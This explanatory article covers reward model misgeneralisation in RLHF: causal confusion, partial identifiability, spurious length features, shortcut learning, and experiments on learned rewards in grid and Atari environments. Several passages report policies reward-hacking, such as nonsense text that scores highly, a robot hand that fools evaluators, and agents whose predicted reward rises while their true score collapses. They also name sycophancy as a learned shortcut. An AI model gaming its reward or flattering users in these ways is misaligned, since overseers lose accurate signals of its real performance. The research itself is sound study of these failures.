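# Reward Model Misgeneralisation and Causal Confusion

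## What is a reward model, and what does it mean for one to misgeneralise?

A reward model is a learned function that scores behaviour, such as a robot's movement or a chatbot's answer, in place of human judges while developers train an AI system. It misgeneralises when it fits correct human judgements but gives wrong scores to behaviour unlike the behaviour people judged.

In reinforcement learning, a machine learning system tries out actions and adjusts itself to collect more reward. In a video game the points can serve as the reward, but for many other tasks nobody knows how to write one down. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. A designer can write a simple formula over the robot's sensors, but the robot will often find a way to raise the formula's value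 without doing what the designer wanted. A person could score the robot instead, but such systems need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, too many for a person to watch. The solution was to collect a small number of human judgements, train a reward model to predict them, and use that model to score the rest.

### The three steps of RLHF

This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023), a survey of the method's weaknesses, divides RLHF into collecting feedback, fitting a reward model, and optimising a policy. The policy is the system being trained, seen as a rule for choosing actions or text.

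In the 2017 experiments, contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and picked the better clip, typically in three to five seconds. These recorded choices are called preference data. A neural network learned to predict the choices, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm trained the policy to raise the predicted reward. These steps ran at the same time, so people kept comparing clips of the policy's latest behaviour. Most of the tasks took between half an hour and five hours of human time. Teaching a simulated robot to do a backflip, whose reward would be hard to write as a formula, took about an hour.

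Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the method to GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of the time. They added a preliminary stage in which about 40 contractors wrote model answers for GPT-3 to imitate. The contractors then ranked between four and nine machine-written answers to each prompt (nine answers yield 36 pairs), and a reward model learned from the rankings over some 33,000 prompts. Finally the language model trained against the reward model's score, minus a penalty for drifting from its starting point:

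$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{0}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the answer, $\pi$ is the policy in training, and $\pi_0$ is the policy before this stage. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly drift from $\pi_0$ is penalised. The average of the logarithm over the policy's answers is the KL divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. The team included the penalty because they expected the policy to over-optimise the reward model without it.

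The method spread because of its results. Labellers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters.

### From comparisons to scores

People supply choices, and the policy needs numbers. The usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the probability of preferring A to B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

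$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

If A scores one point more than B, the formula gives $1/(1+e^{-1}) \approx 0.73$, a 73% chance that a person picks A. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of three points gives about 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. For video clips, $r(A)$ is the sum of the rewards at each moment in the clip.

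Training adjusts the reward function so that the choices people actually made come out as probable as possible. It does so by minimising the cross-entropy loss

$$L(r) = -\sum \log P(\text{chosen} \succ \text{rejected})$$

over all recorded comparisons. Take the pair with a one-point gap. If the person chose A, the pair adds $-\log 0.73 \approx 0.31$ to the loss. If the person chose B, it adds about 1.31, and training pushes the two scores towards each other and, if nothing else holds them, past each other. Adding the same constant to every score changes nothing, since only differences enter.

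The loss has no term for why people chose an answer. A reward model can lower it by relying on any property that separates chosen from rejected answers in the data, whether or not people cared about that property.

### Correct labels, wrong scores

Developers usually check a reward model on comparisons they held back from training. Ouyang and colleagues found that their reward models predicted the choices of the labellers who had supplied the training data 72.4% of the time, and those of new labellers 69.6% of the time. This is about as good as one could hope for, since two of their labellers agreed with each other on only 72.6% of comparisons. But such a test uses much the same prompts and kinds of answer as the training data, so it gives little information about the different kinds of answer a policy starts to produce during training. A difference between the inputs a model learned from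 and those it later receives is called a distribution shift. A reward model misgeneralises when it fits correct labels well but gives wrong scores after the shift.

A model can misgeneralise through causal confusion, in which it relies on something that accompanies the cause of the label instead of on the cause. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard example, a neural network that learns to drive by copying a human driver. The network receives a camera image of the windscreen and the dashboard, which has a lamp that lights up whenever the driver brakes. A driver who was braking a moment ago is usually still braking, so the lamp predicts braking very well in the recordings, perhaps better than a pedestrian in the road does. The network learns to brake when the lamp is on, and it does well on recordings held back from training. On the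 road, the lamp lights only after the car brakes, so the network never starts braking. An identical network with the dashboard masked out drives well.

The driving story is a thought experiment, but de Haan and colleagues also built measurable versions of it. In the Atari game Pong, they printed a small number on the screen showing the previous action. A network trained on these images predicted the expert's moves on held-out data better than one trained without the number, but it played worse. They also cite an earlier driving-simulator experiment by other researchers, in which networks given the car's recent path predicted the expert more accurately but had nearly twice as many collisions. That result is consistent with causal confusion but doesn't prove it, because a car's history contains much more information than its last action. The Pong comparison is cleaner because only the printed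 number differed.

De Haan and colleagues studied learners that copy actions. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) applied the same idea to reward models. They assume a true reward, which the reward model should approximate, and divide the features of a situation into those that affect the true reward and "nuisance variables" that do not. A nuisance variable is a spurious feature if it still correlates with preference in the data, either because it shares a cause with something people care about or because of how the data were collected. Casper and colleagues give an example from language models. If a model's confident answers also tend to be correct, a reward model trained on comparisons of its answers will learn to reward a confident tone.

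Misgeneralisation is a broader term than causal confusion because a reward model can misgeneralise without relying on a spurious feature. It can use all the right variables but combine them in a way that happens to work on the training data and fails elsewhere.

### Failures that resemble misgeneralisation

Several other things can go wrong in RLHF and lead to similar bad behaviour, and they call for different remedies.

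The people who label a reward model's training data may make mistakes. Casper and colleagues describe an attempt to teach a robot hand to grasp an object, in which evaluators watched 2D renderings of a 3D scene. They couldn't tell whether the hand was on the object or in front of it, so the policy learned to hold the hand in front of the object instead of grasping it. The reward model had learned the evaluators' mistaken judgements. A second camera angle might have solved this, but more comparisons from the same angle would not have.

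A single reward function may also be unable to express what people want. A person's preferences can depend on context and change over time, and people differ from one another; Casper and colleagues cite agreement rates between 63% and 77% in three large preference datasets. Suppose that 60% of users prefer short answers and 40% prefer long ones. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry rewards score short answers 0.41 points higher, which correctly predicts the 60/40 split. But a policy that simply maximises this reward gives short answers to everyone, including the 40% who prefer long ones.

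Reward hacking happens when a *policy* finds and exploits an error in the reward. For example, language models trained without a KL penalty often end up producing nonsensical text that the reward model scores highly. Misgeneralisation is a property of the reward model and can exist before any policy is trained on it. Either can occur alone. A reward model's errors about answers that no policy ever produces do no harm, and policies also hack hand-written rewards, which involve no reward model. In RLHF the two usually occur together, and Casper and colleagues treat them under one heading, which is reasonable for a survey but makes it easy to overlook which component needs repair.

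In goal misgeneralisation, the reward is correct throughout training, but the policy still learns the wrong goal. The best-known example is from the video game CoinRun, where an agent trained on levels with the coin always at the far right learned to run right, and ran past the coin when researchers moved it. The agent confused correlated features, as a misgeneralised reward model does, but the error was in the policy rather than the reward. This makes the error detectable from the score, which is low when the agent misses the coin, whereas a misgeneralised reward model gives bad behaviour a high score.

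These failures are hard to tell apart in a deployed system because the only check on the reward model is more human approval, the same signal that trained it. Tien and colleagues therefore fixed the true reward in advance and generated the preferences from it by computer, so they could measure exactly how far the learned reward and the resulting behaviour departed from what they had specified.

### Where developers use reward models in late 2026

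According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Ouyang and colleagues' training method was the accepted way to turn a raw language model into an assistant around the time ChatGPT was released. As of late 2026, a reward model trained on human comparisons is one of several sources of reward.

Developers often don't need a reward model for mathematics and programming, because a program can compare the answer with a known solution or run the code against tests. These verifiable rewards establish whether an answer is correct, but *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) points out that a developer may also want to reward style, consistency or length, and must still decide how much each counts.

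For open-ended tasks, many researchers have turned to rubrics, which are written lists of criteria. A second language model acts as judge and decides whether an answer meets each one. *Beyond Score Prediction* (2026), on the automatic marking of essays, gives the usual formula:

$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

where $c_j$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $j$ and 0 if not, and $w_j$ is the criterion's weight. With three criteria of weight 3, 2 and 1, an answer that meets the first and the last earns 4/6, or 0.67.

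Two laboratory reports from 2026 show developers combining these parts differently. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes using rule-based checks and test cases where they suffice. For tasks that are hard to verify, DeepSeek replaced the conventional reward model, which outputs only a number, with a generative reward model, a language model that reasons about an answer before scoring it, guided by rubrics. The model being trained does this scoring itself, and reinforcement learning improves both its judging and its answering. DeepSeek reports that it needed only a small set of human annotations and that, by its own assessment, the scoring is highly robust. *GLM-5* (2026), from the Chinese developer Z.ai, describes combining fixed rules, generative reward models and "outcome reward models", which are learned scorers. Z.ai keeps the outcome models because their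 scores vary little and training with them is efficient, but concedes that policies exploit superficial patterns in them more easily. It does not specify whether it trained these scorers on human comparisons or other data. Two reports are also too few to establish what is common among developers.

A rubric makes the criteria visible, which a bare score does not. But a learned model still judges whether an answer meets them, so the quality of the reward depends heavily on the quality of the judge. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, had several language models judge whether summaries were faithful to their source articles. They did worse than a model trained on human ratings of such summaries. Two of the strongest, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, agreed with each other 89% of the time, whereas human raters agree with one another 73% of the time. Gehrmann takes this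 as a sign that both models respond to similar features of the text, although quirks in the human annotations may account for part of their lower accuracy.

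## Why can many reward functions fit the same preferences?

The loss measures only how well a reward model predicts people's choices. Two reward functions that predict the same choices therefore get the same loss, even if a policy trained on one would behave very differently from a policy trained on the other.

Many reward functions can fit the same preferences for two reasons. Some differences between reward functions would not affect any comparison people could make, so even unlimited data would not reveal them. Researchers call this partial identifiability. Other differences would affect some comparisons, but nobody collected those comparisons. This limited coverage causes most of the harm.

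### What unlimited data leave open

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2023), Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues worked out how much of a reward function each kind of data determines. They treat a data source as a function $f$ from a reward function $R$ to the data $R$ would produce. For preference data, $f(R)$ is the probability that a person prefers one trajectory (a sequence of states and actions, such as everything a robot does from start to finish) to another, for every pair of trajectories. If $f(R_1) = f(R_2)$, no amount of such data can distinguish $R_1$ from $R_2$, and a learning algorithm could return either. Each data source therefore divides reward functions into groups whose members would produce identical data.

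They describe the use of a reward function in the same way, as a function $g$. Usually $g(R)$ is the optimal policy, meaning the one that collects the most reward on average. The application tolerates the ambiguity in the data if all the reward functions in a group give the same result:

$$f(R_1) = f(R_2) \implies g(R_1) = g(R_2)$$

Doubling every reward doesn't change which policy is best, so someone who wants only the best policy can use data that don't determine the reward's scale.

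To describe the groups, Skalse and colleagues list the changes one can make to a reward function without changing the data. One is potential shaping, which reinforcement learning researchers have studied since 1999:

$$R_2(s,a,s') = R_1(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here $s$ is the state before action $a$, and $s'$ is the state after it. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that arrive later. The potential $\Phi$ gives each state a number, which must be zero in states that end the task but can be anything in other states.

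Suppose a robot moves through a building, $\gamma$ is 0.9, and $\Phi$ is 10 in the hall and zero elsewhere. Entering the hall brings an extra reward of $0.9 \times 10 = 9$. Leaving on the next step brings a penalty of 10, which is discounted to 9 and cancels the bonus. If the robot stays in the hall forever, it loses 1 on every step, and the discounted sum of those losses is also 9. Either way, the discounted extra rewards sum to zero, so the robot's best policy stays the same.

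Another change is $S'$-redistribution, where $S'$ is the next state, treated as random:

$$\mathbb{E}[R_1(s,a,S')] = \mathbb{E}[R_2(s,a,S')]$$

Two reward functions related in this way can value the possible outcomes of an action differently, as long as the action's average reward is the same. For example, suppose a robot puts a cup on a shelf, where it stays 90% of the time and falls 10% of the time. The true reward is 1 if the cup stays and −9 if it falls, while a perverse alternative gives −1 if it stays and 9 if it falls. Both average to zero, so an expert who plans by average reward would act identically under either, and watching the expert can't distinguish them. But a person can distinguish them immediately by comparing a video of the cup standing with one of it falling.

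Trajectory comparisons can narrow down the reward function more than demonstrations can. Skalse and colleagues show that if people choose exactly as the Bradley–Terry model predicts, unlimited data comparing every possible pair of trajectory fragments would determine the reward of every transition (a step from one state to another) that can occur. The result is this strong because the fragments can have any length, including zero. For example, people could compare a single step with an empty clip, which has a reward of zero. If they preferred the step 73% of the time, its reward would have to be about 1.

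If people compare only complete trajectories, their choices rule out fewer reward functions. The bonus for entering the hall cancels out by the end of a complete trajectory, so no comparison reveals it. Formally, the data determine the reward up to potential shaping, with the same potential in every starting state. They also don't determine the reward for any transition that no trajectory can reach.

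These results depend on people making mistakes in the way the Bradley–Terry model assumes. If people choose one trajectory over another 73% of the time, that rate shows how much better it is. If they always chose the better trajectory, their choices would provide less information, because they would show only how the trajectories rank.

### When this ambiguity does harm

Most of this ambiguity is harmless as long as the environment stays the same. Skalse and colleagues find that Bradley–Terry comparisons of either fragments or complete trajectories are enough to compute an optimal policy. Potential shaping doesn't change which policy is best, and a policy never collects the reward for a transition it can't make. For a chatbot, adding a constant to the score of every answer to a prompt changes neither the comparisons between those answers nor which one scores highest.

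Even error-free comparisons can be insufficient to identify the reward function. Suppose people always prefer outcome A to B and B to C. Rewards of 10, 9 and 0 fit these choices, and so do rewards of 10, 1 and 0. A policy must choose between getting B for certain and a gamble with equal chances of A and C. The gamble is worth 5 on average under both sets of rewards, so the policy should take B under the first set and gamble under the second.

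The length of the clips also matters. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) proves that when two clips have the same number of steps, adding a constant to the reward for every step leaves the choice probabilities unchanged but can change the optimal policy in tasks that end on success or failure. The choice probabilities stay the same because the constant raises both clips' totals equally. Suppose a robot in a maze gets −1 for every step until it finds the exit. Its best policy is to leave as quickly as possible. If 2 is added to each step's reward, the robot gets +1 for every step it spends in the maze, so its best policy is never to leave. The stronger result from Skalse and colleagues doesn't have this problem, because comparing clips of different lengths would reveal the constant.

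More serious problems arise when the reward is learned in one environment and used in another. Suppose the robot moves to a kitchen with a sloping shelf, where cups fall half the time. Putting a cup on the shelf now has an average true reward of −4, but the perverse alternative gives it +4. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that if a data source can't detect $S'$-redistribution, then whatever average rewards you choose for the actions whose outcome probabilities have changed, some reward function that fits the data will assign them. So a reward function that fits perfectly in the old environment can still be arbitrarily wrong about those actions in the new one.

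That theorem applies to demonstrations but not directly to Bradley–Terry comparisons, which do detect a redistribution of reward among outcomes that people can see. But comparisons don't determine the reward for transitions that were impossible or unreachable in the training environment. If a cupboard was locked in the training kitchen, no comparison shows what happens when the robot opens it. In a kitchen where the cupboard is unlocked, the learned reward for opening it depends on the learning algorithm rather than on people's choices.

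### Quality and length

Real datasets are finite, and they leave many comparisons out even in a fixed environment. A small example shows why this matters. Suppose every answer from a chatbot has a quality $q$ and a length $l$, and the true reward is $2q$. The reward model has the form

$$r = aq + bl$$

and training has to find the weights $a$ and $b$. The correct weights are 2 and 0. But in the training data better answers are also longer, and in every pair the difference in length, $\Delta l$, equals the difference in quality, $\Delta q$. The model's score difference for a pair is then

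$$a\,\Delta q + b\,\Delta l = (a+b)\,\Delta q$$

Only the sum of the weights affects the prediction, so any weights that add up to 2 predict exactly the same choices as the true reward, both on the training data and on held-out pairs of the same kind. Collecting more such pairs would not help identify the true weights.

Now take a new pair in which the first answer is better by one unit but shorter by three. The reward functions that agreed on all the training data disagree completely:

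| Weights $(a, b)$ | Score difference | Predicted probability that people prefer the better answer |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 2 | 0.88 |
| (1, 1) | −2 | 0.12 |
| (0, 2) | −6 | 0.002 |

Unlike differences from potential shaping, these differences show up in comparisons. If developers showed this one pair to enough people, the results would distinguish the three functions.

### Which weights gradient descent finds

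All of these weights fit equally well, but training returns only one of them. Reward models learn by gradient descent, which changes the weights in small steps in whichever direction lowers the loss fastest. For a single comparison, the step is

$$(\text{change in } a,\ \text{change in } b) \propto (1-p)\,(\Delta q,\ \Delta l)$$

where the differences are those between the chosen and the rejected answer, and $p$ is the probability the model currently gives to that choice. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, start from this formula in their analysis of how spurious features gain weight. The weights always move along the feature differences in the data, and a choice that the model predicted badly moves them further.

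In the example, $\Delta l$ always equals $\Delta q$, so training always changes $a$ and $b$ by the same amount. If both start at zero, they rise together until their sum reaches 2. There, the updates from pairs in which people chose the better answer cancel those from pairs in which they chose the worse one, and training stops at $a = b = 1$. Half of every score difference in the training data then comes from length, even though nobody cared about length.

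Suppose instead that length differences are three times as large as quality differences. The score difference is now $(a + 3b)\,\Delta q$, so the model fits whenever $a + 3b = 2$. Each step also raises $b$ three times as much as $a$, which leads to weights of (0.2, 0.6). Quality contributes 0.2 to the score difference per unit of quality, and length contributes $3 \times 0.6 = 1.8$, or 90% of the total. In general, if length differences are $k$ times as large as quality differences, length contributes a share of

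$$\frac{k^2}{1+k^2}$$

This is 10% when $k$ is 1/3, 50% when $k$ is 1, and 90% when $k$ is 3. A feature that varies more contributes more to the score, both because its weight grows faster and because each unit of weight has a larger effect.

The ratio $k$ depends on the units. Measuring length in units a third as large turns the first case into the second, although the answers and choices are the same. A neural network has no explicit units, but its internal signals for length and quality differ in strength, and developers don't usually choose those strengths.

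The solution also depends on the starting weights. From (1, 0), with $k$ equal to 1, the weights each rise by 0.5 to reach (1.5, 0.5). Gradient descent goes to the closest solution, so a model that starts with more weight on quality keeps that advantage. Zero is the simplest starting point to analyse, but it isn't realistic, because reward models for text usually start from a language model that has already learned a great deal about text.

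### When the correlation is imperfect

In real data, quality and length vary separately at least a little. If people's choices also follow the Bradley–Terry model with the true reward, the loss is lowest only at the correct weights, (2, 0), and we could find them with unlimited data. But it may take a lot of data and training to get there.

Suppose quality and length have equal variance and a correlation of 0.99. Near the start of training, gradient descent corrects the sum of their weights at a rate proportional to $1 + 0.99$ and the split between them at a rate proportional to $1 - 0.99$, so it corrects the sum about 200 times faster. The weights first go almost to (1, 1) and then drift slowly towards (2, 0), so if training stops early they stay close to (1, 1). Estimating the split to a given precision also takes about 50 times as much data as it would if the features were uncorrelated.

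Moya and colleagues make a stronger claim about direct preference optimisation (DPO), which skips the separate reward model and fits the language model itself to the preferences with a Bradley–Terry loss. For the simple policies in their theory, this is the same calculation as in the quality-and-length example. They prove that a spurious feature almost always keeps some weight, even with unlimited data, if chosen answers have more of it on average or if it correlates with features that matter. A follow-up, *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026), concludes that more comparisons from the same distribution don't remove the model's reliance on spurious features.

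However, the theorem uses a simplified loss that approximates the exact one only when score differences are small. With the exact loss, training still leads to the correct weights if choices follow the Bradley–Terry model and the features vary separately. So the theorem alone doesn't show that training would fail even with unlimited data, and the experiments are better evidence about actual training.

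A post about the paper, *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, describes two experiments. In one, the researchers trained a neural network on between 2,000 and 128,000 pairs and then reversed the spurious correlations. The network chose correctly only about 25% of the time, regardless of how many pairs it had trained on. In the other, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta, had to recommend one of two hotels. Price, distance, star rating and amenities determined which was better, while irrelevant details such as street number and lobby size correlated with the hotel's true value at 0.99. After training, the model chose the better hotel 92% of the time when this correlation held, 74% when the researchers removed it and 64% when they reversed it. The model had clearly learned something about the features that mattered, since 64% is better than chance.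 But the researchers built in an extreme correlation, and length and quality may be much easier to separate in ordinary preference data.

Developers can address limited coverage by collecting comparisons in which the features vary separately, including pairs of equally good answers. This works only if people's choices follow quality. Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, consider several labellers with different biases. Under their assumptions, one can separate what all the labellers respond to from what only some of them respond to. But if length sways every labeller, the fault is in the labels themselves, which look exactly like those of people who value length.

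### Deep networks

A real reward model is a deep neural network that has to extract features such as quality and length from text, rather than receiving them as numbers. Some features are easier to extract than others. Researchers call a network's reliance on spurious features shortcut learning, and they have studied it mostly in image classifiers.

In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it. They generated data with two hidden features and made one more available by increasing its scale. When both features predicted the label 90% of the time, networks relied more on the larger one. When the larger feature was 64 times the scale of the other but predicted the label only 85% of the time, networks still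 relied on it more than the statistically best classifier would. This bias grew as the researchers added layers.

Linear models showed almost no such bias. Hermann and colleagues' features were correlated but also varied separately, so one set of weights fit the data best, and the linear models came close to it. In the quality-and-length example, no single set of weights fits best, which is why a linear model could arrive at (0.2, 0.6). The deep networks were biased towards the larger feature even on data that led linear models to roughly the right answer, so limited coverage can't fully explain shortcuts.

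The team found the same pattern with images. They trained ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, on images of a circle and a square, where the colour of each shape indicated the label. The network relied too heavily on the larger shape's colour, even when it was the less reliable predictor. Networks classifying bird photographs relied on the background more than its predictive value justified. Shrinking the background or removing its colour improved accuracy on birds in unusual settings.

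Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, explain part of this through the speed of learning. Their tool is the neural tangent kernel, which describes how a training step on one example changes a network's output on another. In a very wide network, with a squared-error loss, the kernel splits the error into separate components that shrink at different rates:

$$\text{remaining error} = e^{-\eta \lambda t}$$

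Here $t$ is training time, $\eta$ is the learning rate, and $\lambda$ is the component's eigenvalue, which sets how fast the network learns that component. If one component's eigenvalue is ten times another's, the network removes 99% of the error in the first by the time it has removed 37% of the error in the second. The 200-to-1 difference in speed between the sum and the split of the weights also comes from a difference in eigenvalues.

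Lim and colleagues proved that in linear networks, a shortcut present in most training examples has a large eigenvalue and keeps more influence on the output after training. They found similar behaviour in nonlinear networks. In one dataset of handwritten digits, a small patch appeared in the corner of 95% of the images in one class and 5% of those in the other. The components with large eigenvalues responded to the patch instead of the shape of the digit.

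These results come from image classifiers and artificial data. A reward model trained on pairs is also a classifier, since it predicts which of two answers a person chose, so we should expect similar biases. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-Based Reward Learning* takes this view and treats wordiness, an agreeable tone and sycophancy (agreeing with the user regardless of the facts) as shortcuts in reward models. But length is easy to extract from text and correctness often isn't, so the gap in availability could be larger than in pictures of circles and squares. A pretrained language model might also have already narrowed that gap, and we can't determine which is true from the image experiments.

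Chance also affects which solution a deep network reaches. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified when it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data but behave differently in use. A deep network starts from partly random weights and is trained on its data in random order, whereas the quality-and-length model has one starting point and one result. Developers who train the same reward model twice on the same preferences can therefore get two models that do equally well on the test set but score unfamiliar answers differently.

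## What unexpected features do learned rewards turn out to use?

Researchers have found one learned reward that depended on whether a goal was out of sight and another that depended on the score printed on the screen. They found these cues by examining reward networks they had trained in the ordinary way, without planting the cues as a test.

Both examples come from *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (Michaud, Gleave and Russell, 2020). Developers usually judge a learned reward by training a policy on it and watching how the policy behaves. But if the policy does badly, they can't easily tell whether the reward was wrong or the reinforcement learning failed. Michaud and colleagues therefore examined the reward function directly. They also expected reward functions to be easier to understand than policies, because a goal is often simpler than the means of reaching it. For example, if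 a friend is driving you to the airport, you can predict where the car will end up without knowing the route.

Michaud and colleagues recorded the moves of an expert policy, took the true reward for each move from the environment, and used regression to train a neural network, the reward model, to output that number. This gives the network more information than preference comparisons would, and it rules out human error.

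Human labels would have made the results harder to interpret. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018), contractors compared clips of Pong and Breakout and prioritised hitting the ball over scoring points, so the learned reward differed from the game score partly because the contractors wanted something different. When the network is trained by regression on the true reward, any difference must come from the training data or from how the network generalised.

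### A reward for a hidden goal

The simplest environment, CoinFlipGoal, is a grid that the network receives as an 11 × 11 greyscale image. At the start of each episode, a goal block appears at random in the top left or bottom right corner. The agent gets a reward of 1 when it covers the goal, and 0 otherwise. To compute this correctly, the reward function needs the image before the move, $s$, to locate the goal, and the image after the move, $s'$, to check whether the agent now covers it.

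Michaud and colleagues first made saliency maps, which are pictures of how strongly each part of an input affects a network's output. They calculated the gradient

$$\frac{\partial R}{\partial (s, s')}$$

which gives, for each pixel, how much the reward would change if the pixel became slightly brighter. The learned reward responded mainly to pixels in $s'$ and hardly at all to those in $s$, so it couldn't be using the true rule. They guessed that it had learned a different one: output 0 if a goal block is visible after the move, and 1 otherwise.

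This rule works in CoinFlipGoal because there is always exactly one goal, and the agent hides it by standing on it. Reaching the goal causes it to disappear, much as braking causes the brake lamp to light up in the driving example. Recordings of less skilled agents in the same environment would have added little, since those agents can also hide the goal only by reaching it. Preferences between such recordings would not have exposed the rule either, since the rule and the true reward predict the same choices.

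To test their guess, Michaud and colleagues made counterfactuals, images altered by hand to show situations that could not occur in CoinFlipGoal. In the first, they removed the goal. The correct reward was 0, but the network's output was close to 1, as if the agent had just reached the goal. In the second, they put goals in both corners and placed the agent on one of them. The correct reward was 1, but the output was close to 0, because the other goal was still visible. In the third, they added many goals. The correct reward was again 1, but the output was a large negative number.

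The third result also corrects the guess, which predicts an output of 0 however many goals are visible. The network seems to start from about 1 and subtract something for the goals it detects. The two explanations predict the same outputs on the training images, which contain only one goal.

### The score display in Seaquest

Michaud and colleagues then trained reward models on two Atari games. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, and in Seaquest, the player steers a submarine and shoots enemies. Each model took the four latest frames as input. Single pixels matter little in such large images, so they blurred one region at a time and recorded how much the predicted reward changed.

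In Breakout, the reward depended most on the area around the ball. This makes sense, since a point is likely when the ball is close to the bricks and moving towards them. In Seaquest, it depended most consistently on the score display.

Seaquest and Breakout both show a score, but they update it at different times. In Seaquest the new score appears in the same time step as the reward, so the network only had to detect that some pixels in the score display had changed. It didn't need to recognise the digits or the submarines. In Breakout the new score appears one step after the reward, too late to be useful, so the network had to use the ball. Whether the network learned anything about the game therefore depended on a one-step difference in timing that is unrelated to good play.

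When Michaud and colleagues removed the score display, the Breakout reward model's outputs stayed the same, but the Seaquest model's became much noisier. They recommend removing the score when testing reward learning on Atari games. Ibarz and colleagues had done so two years earlier, covering the score with a black background so that a reward model couldn't infer the reward from it.

### Good policies from wrong rewards

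A reward function that uses the wrong feature doesn't always produce a bad policy. Michaud and colleagues built another environment, TwoGoals, with a goal in each corner, and used the reward model from CoinFlipGoal in it without retraining. Its outputs were wrong almost everywhere. They were about 0 instead of 1 when the agent reached a goal, and slightly negative instead of 0 elsewhere. Yet policies trained on this reward earned almost as much true reward as policies trained on the correct one, probably because standing on a goal still scored higher than standing anywhere else.

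Michaud and colleagues then describe an environment in which the same reward would fail completely. It contains an object that removes every goal when the agent touches it. The true reward for touching the object is 0, and the agent can never get any reward afterwards. But the learned reward is about 1 whenever no goal is visible, so a policy trained on it would head for the object. They didn't build this environment, but the prediction follows closely from the first counterfactual, in which the network gave a high reward to an image without a goal.

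For the Atari games, policies were trained for 10 million steps on either the true or the learned reward, then evaluated by the true reward they earned. The reward models had all learned from images that included the score.

| Game | Score display | Trained on true reward | Trained on learned reward | Learned as share of true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | Shown | 360.3 | 141.9 | 39% |
| Breakout | Removed | 258.5 | 90.1 | 35% |
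| Seaquest | Shown | 1,746 | 712 | 41% |
| Seaquest | Removed | 934 | 540 | 58% |

The Seaquest policy trained on the learned reward earned 540 when the score was hidden and 712 when it was visible. Michaud and colleagues call these results somewhat comparable and conclude that even a noisy reward missing its main feature can train a policy that does better than chance.

These numbers are weak evidence about how much removing the on-screen score mattered. In Seaquest, removing it reduced the result by 24% for the learned reward, but by 47% for the true reward, which doesn't depend on the display. In Breakout, the reward model's outputs hardly changed, yet the result for the policy trained on them still fell by 37%. The policies also receive the images, so removing the score may have affected them directly, and with one figure per condition we can't tell how much of the change is chance. Policies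 trained on the learned rewards did much worse than those trained on the true ones even when the score was visible, so reliance on the display can't be the main reason for the gap between them.

This mismatch between outputs and behaviour limits what saliency maps can reveal, because they register every change in output, whether or not it affects behaviour. Potential shaping changes the outputs but not the best policy, while swapping the rewards of the best and second-best states changes only two outputs but can change the policy greatly. Michaud and colleagues therefore expect their methods to flag many harmless differences, and they warn that the methods may also miss real problems.

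There is also some doubt about whether saliency maps explain behaviour at all. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019) pointed out that researchers often used them to explain game-playing agents without testing the explanations, and proposed testing them by intervening on the game. Michaud and colleagues' conclusions are safer than most in this respect, because they used the maps to form a guess and then tested it by changing the input. Making such inputs by hand takes time, and Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert later automated it in *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024).

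### Rewards that can't train a second agent

In TwoGoals, a wrong reward trained a good policy. In preference-based learning, the agent and the reward model usually learn together, and researchers often report only how well that agent does. But the agent can learn a good policy even when the learned reward function is useless for training another policy.

Ibarz and colleagues trained agents on nine Atari games, mostly with preferences that a program generated from the true score. For each game, they then froze the reward model from the best run and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agents did not do significantly better than the original ones in any game, even though a finished reward model should make the task easier. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, they did much worse. Their predicted reward rose while their game score collapsed, because they had found behaviour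 that the reward model wrongly scored highly.

The original agents could also find such loopholes, but they couldn't exploit them for long. Once an agent began exploiting one, clips of the behaviour entered the next batch of comparisons, and the reward model learned to score it lower. A frozen reward model can't be corrected this way.

*On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) studies what happens when a new agent is trained on a reward model that was learned alongside another agent. McKinney and colleagues call the original agent the sampler, because it supplies the clips for comparison, and the new agent the relearner. Relearning fails when the relearner earns little true reward even though the sampler did well. They argue that a method with this problem has really learned a policy rather than a reward function, and that the reward model was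 a training aid. That may be enough for someone who only wants the sampler, but not for someone who wants to reuse the reward with a better algorithm or a different kind of agent.

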